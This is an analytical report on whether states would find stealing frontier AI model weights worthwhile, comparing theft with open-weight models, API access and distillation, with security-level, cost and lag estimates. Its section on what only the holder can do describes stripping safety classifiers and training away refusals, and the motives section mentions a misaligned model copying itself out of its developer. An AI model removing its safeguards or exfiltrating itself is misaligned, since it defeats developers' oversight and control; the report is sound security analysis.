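# Is stealing model weights a state's best route to frontier AI?

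## What does frontier AI capability consist of, and where does the "any price" claim come from?

A frontier model is an AI model, released or not, that is about as capable as the best in existence at the time. A handful of companies build these models, and the leading ones are American. Many governments want the models' capabilities. A government without a frontier developer of its own can try to steal a finished model, but it also has other options. Some are legal and cheap, such as downloading a model that its maker gives away or paying to use a better one over the internet. One view in the debate on AI security is that theft is better than all of these options and that states will pay any price for it. Judging that view requires knowing something about what a thief would get.

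### How a model is made and run

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts these numbers slightly whenever the network gets something wrong. The final numbers are the model weights. They are stored as a file, which can be run on suitable chips as the trained model. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said this file is probably several terabytes for the leading models. Toner heads a Georgetown University research center on security and technology and is a former OpenAI board member.

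Developers use computing power (usually "compute"), data and algorithms to produce a model's weights. Most of the compute and data go into pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on smaller, chosen datasets and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. Training compute is the computation used to produce the model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

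The data include trillions of words of text scraped from the internet, examples people have written for training, and a growing amount of material generated by other AI models. The algorithms are the methods for designing the network, choosing the order of its training, and cleaning the data. Many of these methods are public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, calls the valuable unpublished ones "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train and run.

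The gains from better methods and more chips multiply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain each year from methods alone. Training compute for frontier models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. Together, these gains have increased "effective compute" (raw compute adjusted for better methods) more than tenfold a year. A state that has only the chips or only the methods gets only part of that growth.

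Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes chips just as training does. A single answer costs very little. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. But total use adds up, and Miles Brundage pointed out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that most computing hardware runs models rather than training them. Adding inference compute, the computation used to run a model, has also become a way to make models more capable. Reasoning models work through a problem in explicit intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per question and gives better results on hard ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the progress since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, and less of it to larger models.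 The same weights can therefore do more for an owner with many chips than for an owner with few.

Companies also add software that lets the model search the web, operate other programs or plan a long task. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around several models. So the capability a customer sees comes from the weights, the chips that run them and this software. The weights are by far the hardest of the three to reproduce without the developer's resources, which is why the debate about theft centers on them.

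Developers let outsiders use a model in two main ways. They can offer access through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one program use another. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Developers can also publish the weights for anyone to download, in which case the model is called open-weight.

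### The argument for paying any price

The argument is that frontier AI will matter decisively to states and that stolen weights give a state the full capability, so states will pay whatever the theft costs.

The claim that frontier AI would be decisive is mostly a forecast. Toner told the Senate that the leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Toner defined as AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. Toner argued that such AI would reshape the economy and transform the international order, even if it arrives later than the companies expect. Some of the stakes are already concrete. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State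 Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, noted that an adversary with the same discoveries could in theory unlock huge amounts of sensitive Western data. Any intelligence service would want that access, but it falls well short of deciding a contest between great powers.

Stolen weights give a thief almost all of the capability, because they are the product of the developer's compute, data and methods. RAND wrote in 2024 that someone who holds the weight file needs only inference compute and the model's architecture (the structure of the network) to use it, and that an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe a stolen weight file as immediately usable, with no further research. The thief does not get the developer's data centers, however, and may not get its software.

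The "any price" claim takes its wording from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* includes a long chapter on lab security. Aschenbrenner predicted that America's adversaries would "wake up to AGI" within a few years and that AI would then become every intelligence agency's top priority. Agencies would use extraordinary means and "pay any cost to infiltrate the AI labs", including billions of dollars, thousands of employees and, at the extreme, special operations teams.

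So the claim holds only once states see AI as their top priority. Aschenbrenner did not think China had reached that point in 2024. He called this the "saving grace" of the labs' weak security, because they only had to stay ahead of the espionage that China was actually attempting. He also did not think the weights that existed then would be of much use to a thief. Stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would do little for China without the recipe behind it. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could set copies of it to work on building its successors, and any American lead would vanish. That case was hypothetical in 2024 and is less so now. By June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was already writing of AI systems that "begin to accelerate their own development" (CNAS 2026).

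Aschenbrenner's sentence is also broader than the version people tend to argue about. It concerns infiltrating the labs, and a spy inside a lab can take more than weights. In the same chapter, he treats the labs' algorithmic secrets as more urgent to protect at the time than the weights, and values them at ten to a hundred times a rival's compute. A state could therefore pay an enormous sum to get into a lab for something other than the weights.

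"Any cost" doesn't specify an amount, but RAND's 2024 study provides a rough scale. It sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
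| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, terrorist group, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group on a routine operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top priority |

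Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the scale on the defenders' side. A developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker, and so on up, although for SL5 RAND goes no further than a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Aschenbrenner's condition, then, amounts to states treating AI labs as OC5 targets. States have mounted operations on that scale before. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, a figure that Brundage cites in explaining why some people believe that nobody can protect AI systems from a determined state. (Brundage disagrees with them, at least about weights.)

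It is hard to tell from outside whether any state now ranks AI that high. Foreign intelligence services are certainly interested. Ana Maria Constantin wrote in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (November 2026) that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA as foreign spies targeted AI labs. But this interest doesn't show that AI is a top priority, and states may not have had to show how much they would spend. Faisal, relaying a *Financial Times* story of December 4, 2026, wrote that two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in its August risk report that its safeguards were not meant to stop state attackers with novel attack methods, and that no frontier developer did better. If that is right, a capable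 state might get the weights with an OC4 operation, for a hundredth of the OC5 budget.

### The routes and the tests

Stealing the weights is one of six routes a state can take to frontier AI. It can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. It can buy API access to a closed model, openly or through intermediaries. It can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can acquire developers' algorithmic insights through espionage or by hiring the researchers who know them. Or it can train a frontier model itself, with its own chips, data and staff.

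Several of these are already in use. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA all say that China-based companies distill American frontier models (Kevin Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, September 2026). An April 2026 White House memorandum, quoted by CNAS, describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Toner stressed to the Senate that distillation cannot copy a model outright. It supplies training data that lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the training process, but the developer must still run the rest.

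This report compares the routes on five tests. The first is capability, meaning how close the result comes to the best existing model, and on which tasks. A convenient measure is the lag, the time by which a state's best available model trails the frontier. The second test is delay, the time before a route produces anything. An espionage operation might take three years to prepare and then eliminate the lag at once, while an open-weight model is ready the same day but may stay months behind permanently. The third test is how much money and how many skilled people a route requires and, for illegal routes, the consequences of getting caught.

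Computing power needs a separate test because money cannot always buy it. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced AI chips. A state that steals or downloads a model needs compute only for inference, while a state that trains its own also needs compute for training. The last test is independence from the supplier. A company can monitor API customers, refuse some of their requests and close their accounts, but it cannot do this to someone who holds the weights. However, a thief gets no updates, so the stolen model falls behind as newer models are developed.

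The best route depends on what the state wants. It may want the cheapest route that is good enough, which for translating documents or sorting intelligence reports might well be downloading a free model. A government in a crisis may want the fastest route. A state may also have a goal that only one route can reach, such as running an unreleased model in secret on its own machines.

A state can run an open-weight model, improve it by distilling a closed one, recruit researchers, build data centers and try to steal weights, all at the same time. Theft should therefore be judged by how much stolen weights add to what the state could get by its other routes. A stolen model may be worth billions to a state that has nothing comparable, and far less to one whose own best model trails it by a few months.

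## What would stolen weights give a state, and what would they cost?

A state that has a model's weights can do several things that a paying customer cannot. RAND (2024) wrote that, for anyone who holds the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

### What only the holder can do

A state that runs its own copy of a model avoids the risk that the developer will see what it is doing and intervene. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes hacking operations that people ran with Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disrupted the activity in each case and, where it thought fit, passed what it had learned to the authorities and other companies. An intelligence service in that position would lose its tool in the middle of an operation, and would have shown an American company, and perhaps the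 US government, what it was working on.

Nobody can switch off a stolen copy either, whereas a government can order a developer to close thousands of accounts. This probably matters most to armed forces, which have good reason not to base their plans on a service that an adversary controls.

Stealing the weights also lets a state escape the developer's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. The classifiers are not in the weight file, so a thief avoids them entirely. The trained refusals are in the weights, but Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the holder can train them away.

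A thief who copied the weights behind Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5, would also have its restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. In a 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic describes them as "two configurations" of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the two have identical weights and that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only.

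Finally, a state holding the weights could retrain the model on intelligence reports, weapons tests or intercepted messages that it would never send to a foreign company. It could also use the model to train smaller ones. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that Chinese developers could get around American chip controls this way, since smaller models need fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already transferred reasoning ability from its large R1 model to smaller ones. But small models tend to lose some ability on the hardest tasks, which are the ones a state would want a stolen frontier model for.

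### What the file leaves out

The weights reveal the model's architecture but, as Banerjee says, "not much else". They don't show how the developer chose and cleaned the data, in what order it trained the network, how it designed the rewards for reinforcement learning, or which experiments failed. A thief can run and adapt the model without knowing any of this, but would find it harder to build a better one.

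Stolen weights also come without the training data, although a state could scrape the public text and buy more data from the commercial suppliers that, according to RAND, developers often use. The examples that experts wrote for the company would be harder to replace, as would the team that knows why the training run worked. The state may also lack the software around the model, and if its chips differ from the developer's, it would have to do its own engineering to make the model run efficiently.

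The weights could give away more if a company trained a model on its internal documents, or let it keep learning while it worked inside the company. Some trade secrets could then end up in the weights, and Banerjee thinks a thief could extract them by prompting the model. A commenter on the post doubted that developers put such material in the training data, or that prompting would recover it. The possibility is less far-fetched now that models do so much of the work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems. But using a model on a codebase does not change its weights, so the secrets would get in only if the company trained on that work afterwards.

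Banerjee adds that an attacker who manages to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. That is plausible, but then the state has used two routes at once, and what it learned from the secrets shouldn't count as a benefit of stealing the weights.

### Which motives make sense for a state

Banerjee's post lists seven reasons why someone might steal frontier weights. Banerjee says the post was written hastily and doubts several of the reasons. Most of these doubts are stronger when the thief is a state.

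Banerjee thinks a country like Russia could not sell access to a stolen model at a price that competes with OpenAI's, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Even if the stolen model were better than anything on sale, its developer would presumably release it in response. The developer could also identify the stolen model, for instance by training it to react to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the suspect service. The Cipher Brief describes a more workable approach, in which Chinese companies sell cheap models distilled from the stolen one. That could hurt American companies, but the gain would be commercial, and states have other ways to subsidize an industry.

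Selling the weights to another government could be more lucrative, since Banerjee guesses that some might pay $100 million or more. But Banerjee also gives reasons to doubt this: a buyer could not make the money back by selling access, would learn little about building models, and could download an open model only a few months behind. Banerjee also assumes that only countries racing to build AGI would want to buy, and a thief in the same race would least want to help those countries.

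Two items on the list have little to do with states. A misaligned model might copy itself out of the company, and hacktivists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be free. A government that published them would reveal its theft, and Banerjee thinks the diplomatic damage makes that unlikely. A state might want the weights to learn how to build better models, but for the reasons above it would learn little from the weights alone.

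That leaves misuse and early access. Banerjee's examples of misuse are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. A state has reason to steal weights for these purposes only if safeguards on commercial models block it and the models it already has can't do the job. Those models can probably do much surveillance work, such as transcribing calls and sorting messages. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software is a stronger reason to steal, because having the best model rather than a good one could decide whether an operation works.

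Banerjee sees "decent value" in early access to a model, before its developer releases it, if the model speeds up AI research. If it doesn't, Banerjee is less sure that the model is worth stealing.

These motives get stronger when other ways of using a model without safeguards get harder. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it checks customers more closely and makes distillation more difficult.

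### Models that nobody can buy

Developers have always had models that were not yet for sale. More recently, some models are used heavily inside the company and may never be sold. Anthropic's August report disclosed one, which it calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company told reporters that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them.

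Stealing Model 2 instead of the model behind Anthropic's public product would hardly be worth the extra trouble for a state that wants a better all-round assistant, but it could be worth a good deal to one that wants to speed up its own AI research. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Anthropic's other models on a general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. The gap was much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic left out some general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. He calls the possible theft of Model 2 "extremely bad".

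The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 are a more concrete case. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. A news account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), goes further than the companies did and says they had built software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. No customer could have bought this capability. It would be immediately useful to any state with an archive of intercepted messages, and Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

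However, stealing the weights would not automatically give a thief the discoveries. The thief would have a model able to make them, but would still have to repeat the search, with enough chips and with mathematicians who could judge the results. The public warnings would help a little, since they show that there is something to find. A spy who wanted only the known weaknesses would do better to steal the write-up, which is a much smaller file than the weights. The weights offer the chance to make the next such discovery before anyone has issued a warning about it.

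### How many chips a stolen model needs

Suppose the stolen model has two trillion parameters (weights), each taking up one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB), the same size that Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) uses for a frontier model. To run the model at a useful speed, the state has to load the whole file into the fast memory of AI chips. No single chip has enough fast memory, so the state has to split the file among several.

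| Chip | Fast memory | Chips needed to hold 2,000 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 25 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 7 |

Nvidia's customers usually buy these chips in servers of eight. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 GB of fast memory, so it can hold the model and still have 304 GB free. Each task needs some of this spare memory to keep track of the text the model has read and written so far.

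One loaded copy can work on many tasks at once, since the chips can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. If each task takes 6 GB of memory, the server can handle about 50. A hacking unit that wanted 500 AI workers running around the clock would need ten servers, or 80 chips. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, they would cost $4 million.

For a national workforce of 100,000 AI workers running at once, a state would need 2,000 servers with 16,000 chips, costing around $800 million. They would draw about 32 megawatts if each chip and its cooling took two kilowatts. A million workers would take 160,000 chips and $8 billion. These figures could easily be off by a factor of several in either direction, because tasks differ in how much memory they use and models in how efficiently they use it. Running costs provide a rough check. A worker that produces 50 tokens a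 second without a break produces 4.3 million a day. At RAND's 2024 estimate of up to half a cent per thousand tokens, 100,000 such workers would cost up to about $790 million a year.

The need for chips limits some uses of a stolen model far more than others. A country under strict export controls could still find 80 chips for its best hackers or codebreakers. To use the model across its whole economy, it would need as many chips as some developers use to train a frontier model. AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model, whether the researchers are human or AI.

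A state would also need the chips to run a downloaded model of the same size, so they are not strictly a cost of theft. But they limit what theft can add. If a state has only enough chips to run 10,000 AI workers, stealing a better model improves those workers but doesn't let the state run more of them.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model gets no updates, and the state that stole it would eventually have reached the same level by other routes. How long the advantage lasts therefore depends mainly on how far behind the state was.

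Say that a state's best available model trails the best released one by *L* months. It steals a model that is *u* months ahead of anything released, and it needs *s* months to get the model running. The stolen model is then better than what the state would otherwise have had for

*L + u − s* months.

If a state trails by six months, steals an unreleased model three months ahead of those on sale, and takes one month to set it up, its advantage lasts eight months. A state that trails by two months and steals a model already on sale gets one month of use from it before its own models catch up. The advantage shrinks throughout because the state's other options keep improving, so the average lead over them in the first example is only about four months.

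This makes theft most valuable to the states that are furthest behind, but those states are likely to have the fewest chips and the weakest intelligence services. China, which American officials worry about most, has the means to steal weights but is comparatively close behind (the next section covers the measurements).

A state that could steal weights repeatedly would avoid the problem of stolen models going out of date, because each theft would bring it level with the developer again. Banerjee suspects that labs would tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance", but also says that many chances wouldn't be surprising, because security is hard. An attacker seems more likely to get further chances if the developer doesn't discover the first theft.

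### The exception: a model that speeds up AI research

A stolen model is worth more if it speeds up the state's own researchers. Suppose they work 50% faster with it than with their previous tools. In six months they do nine months' work, and they keep the three extra months of progress even after the stolen model is out of date.

Banerjee gives a more dramatic example, a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. Six months with that model would be worth thirty months of ordinary work. Its developer would have the same speed-up. If the developer had the model to itself, it would gain four months on an unassisted rival every month, so the theft would mainly stop the gap from widening. To overtake the developer, the thief would also need an advantage such as better ideas or more chips.

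As of mid-2026, AI was speeding up AI research moderately. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. If a thief with a six-month advantage got the same boost, it would gain less than six months of progress. The gain would probably be well below that, because the thief's researchers already use their own AI and might have fewer chips for experiments.

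*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is the best-known account of how such a theft could happen. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models that do more and more of its research. The second, Agent-2, triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. In early 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights and uses them at its own leading company, DeepCent. Dean, who wrote the scenario's security supplement, explains the assumptions behind the theft.

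In Dean's scenario, China is about six months behind the best American internal models until the theft. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one national effort, which gives it a single place to bring the stolen weights and the chips to run them. By then OpenBrain has reached only the third of five levels of weight security. Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the same level from stealing the weights in under two months. The scenario's most important assumption is that a lead in research speed compounds, because each model helps build the next one sooner. Without this compounding, Agent-2, the stolen model, would be very good but outdated in about six months.

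Even in this scenario, the theft does not put China ahead, though Dean writes that it significantly narrows the American lead. In response, OpenBrain moves up a security level, and the US government, which finds out within a month, steps in. By December 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-5, which can speed up research a thousandfold. A stolen model that only tripled the pace would be nearly useless by comparison. The theft is worthwhile only if China quickly uses Agent-2 to build its own successors.

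Dean expected the leading American companies to reach the third security level in 2026, and they were at about that level according to the reports of December 2026. The research speed-up in Anthropic's August account was still below twofold, which is short of Agent-2. But Model 2 was well ahead of its predecessors at research in Anthropic's own tests, so a model like Agent-2 may not be far off. When one exists, the case for stealing weights will be much stronger than it was in August.

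### What an operation would cost

RAND's budgets of up to $10 million for an OC4 operation and up to $1 billion for OC5 give only a rough idea of the price. According to Dean's summary of the scale, attackers at the top level also use infrastructure that their states have developed over decades, so a country starting from nothing would pay much more. For states that already have the infrastructure, OC4 operations are routine, and more than 100 take place worldwide each year.

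Which budget a thief needs depends on the target's defenses. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Faisal, but one of the newspaper's sources, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this is well below what they need against China.

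Anthropic objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That is a fair point about precision, since an outsider could easily miss a defense the company keeps quiet. It does less to show that the weights are safe from states, because Anthropic doesn't claim they are. When it introduced its current security standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said the measures protected weights against non-state threats. ai.rud.is reports that fifteen months and several much stronger models later, the standard still covered criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders. The August risk report lists ten protective measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats for six of them in the public version, so an outsider can't tell how well they work.

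A company rated below SL4 can't count on stopping a $10 million operation, though the operation might still fail. If it had a one-in-five chance of success, a state would spend an average of $50 million for each successful theft. At one in twenty, the highest chance that Dean's definition allows at SL4, the average rises to $200 million. Both figures may be too low, because they treat the attempts as independent, and a failed attempt may put the company on its guard. Still, at current levels of security, the theft could cost far less than the $800 million of chips for 100,000 AI workers, and less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a leading model.

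The consequences of being caught may also matter more than the money. If the theft were discovered, the state could face sanctions or retaliation, and developers would tighten their security, making it harder to steal from them again. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why competing companies have put them off. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would take about twelve months to get from the third security level to the fifth. A capable state therefore probably has at least another year to steal weights fairly cheaply.

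### Has any state done it?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its examples were Meta's LLaMA, which someone posted online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. No one has shown that a state was behind either leak.

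Known breaches at the leading American developers have involved things other than weights. The Cipher Brief lists a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of how it designs its AI, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. thezvi recounts that in 2026 a small number of contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without its usual safeguards, but did not give them a copy of the model.

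Dean polled participants at AI security workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't already happened, because a state that had the weights would keep quiet about them, and a developer might not notice the theft or might prefer not to announce it. Slightly better evidence is that, according to US agencies, Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale in 2026. They would have had much less reason to do so if they already had the weights, though an intelligence service could have stolen a model without sharing it with them.

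## How good a substitute are openly released weights?

On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Any government can now do almost everything with this model that a thief could do with stolen weights. A government can run the model in private, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can switch it off. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, put the cost of removing another Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

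Openly released weights can be simple to obtain and run, as one US government agency has shown. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without using the developer's service. Its copy reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests.

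The weights are free, but a state still needs chips to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 3,000 GB, which is too much for one server of eight Nvidia B300 chips but fits easily on two. At $50,000 per chip, the two servers would cost $800,000. A state with less hardware can use a smaller model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

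Downloading also requires some trust in the publisher. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary testing misses. A thief gets a model that the developer built for itself and its customers, rather than only what a foreign company chose to give away. The main drawback of downloading, though, is that the free model is weaker.

### Measuring the lag

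Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They take the day *D* on which an open model came out and its score *S* on some test. Then they look for *T*, the first day on which any closed model on the market had scored at least *S*:

lag = *D* − *T*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. None had by December 3, when the lag was 93 days.

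A state may have to wait longer than this for a particular level of ability. Claude Fable 5 came out in June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to beat it, a state wanting a free equivalent waited about 148 days, even though the model it got was only 64 days behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures something closer to this wait. It sets thresholds on each test and counts the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. This method tends to give longer lags.

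A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, which averages ten current tests (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The leading closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Other measurements put the lag between three and eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average of four months for the best open models of early 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June. CAISI judged the same model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

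Two groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

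| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best since January | 4 (average) |
| yaroslavvb | June | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

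Every model named in the table is Chinese, so the figures also show roughly how far China trails the United States, at least in released models. Some of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models. Until this summer, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). For general ability, the lag now looks closer to three to six months. The Chinese government may have access to slightly better models than the public does, since it could presumably get ones that Chinese companies have not published.

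A state that doesn't want to depend on Chinese models has to accept a longer lag. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why the real gap may be wider

yaroslavvb and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 very different lags because they used different tests. Anyone can read the questions of a public test, and a developer can train a model on them or on similar ones, deliberately or not. The LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared eight private tests with nine public ones and found a lag of eight to ten months on the private tests and four to six on the public ones.

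CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, it scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. There GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Tuning to public tests would explain this, but PortBench may also just demand skills that GLM-5.2 lacks. (CAISI's mathematics scores are less informative. All the models it compared got at least 95%, so the tests could hardly tell them apart.)

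Open models also seem to do worse on long tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's shorter hacking exercises, but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, also did worse on the simulated attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

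This weakness may be temporary. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, at the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could solve any of the long hacking scenarios in one test suite. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Mozilla also estimated that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

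Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind on task length. If the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed model can handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one. A state would notice that difference on a job that takes a skilled person a full day, but not on one that takes an hour. Faster progress at the frontier would make the same lag in months matter more.

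Some features of these tests make the lag look longer than it would be for a state. UK AISI did not tune the open models for its tasks and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A government with good engineers could get better results from them. CAISI tested the closed models with the developers' external safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

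These lags could be too short, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out. If a company had an internal model three months ahead of anything on sale, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would double from three months to six. A thief who stole that model and needed a month to set it up would stay ahead of open models for about five months. With the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lead would last about ten months.

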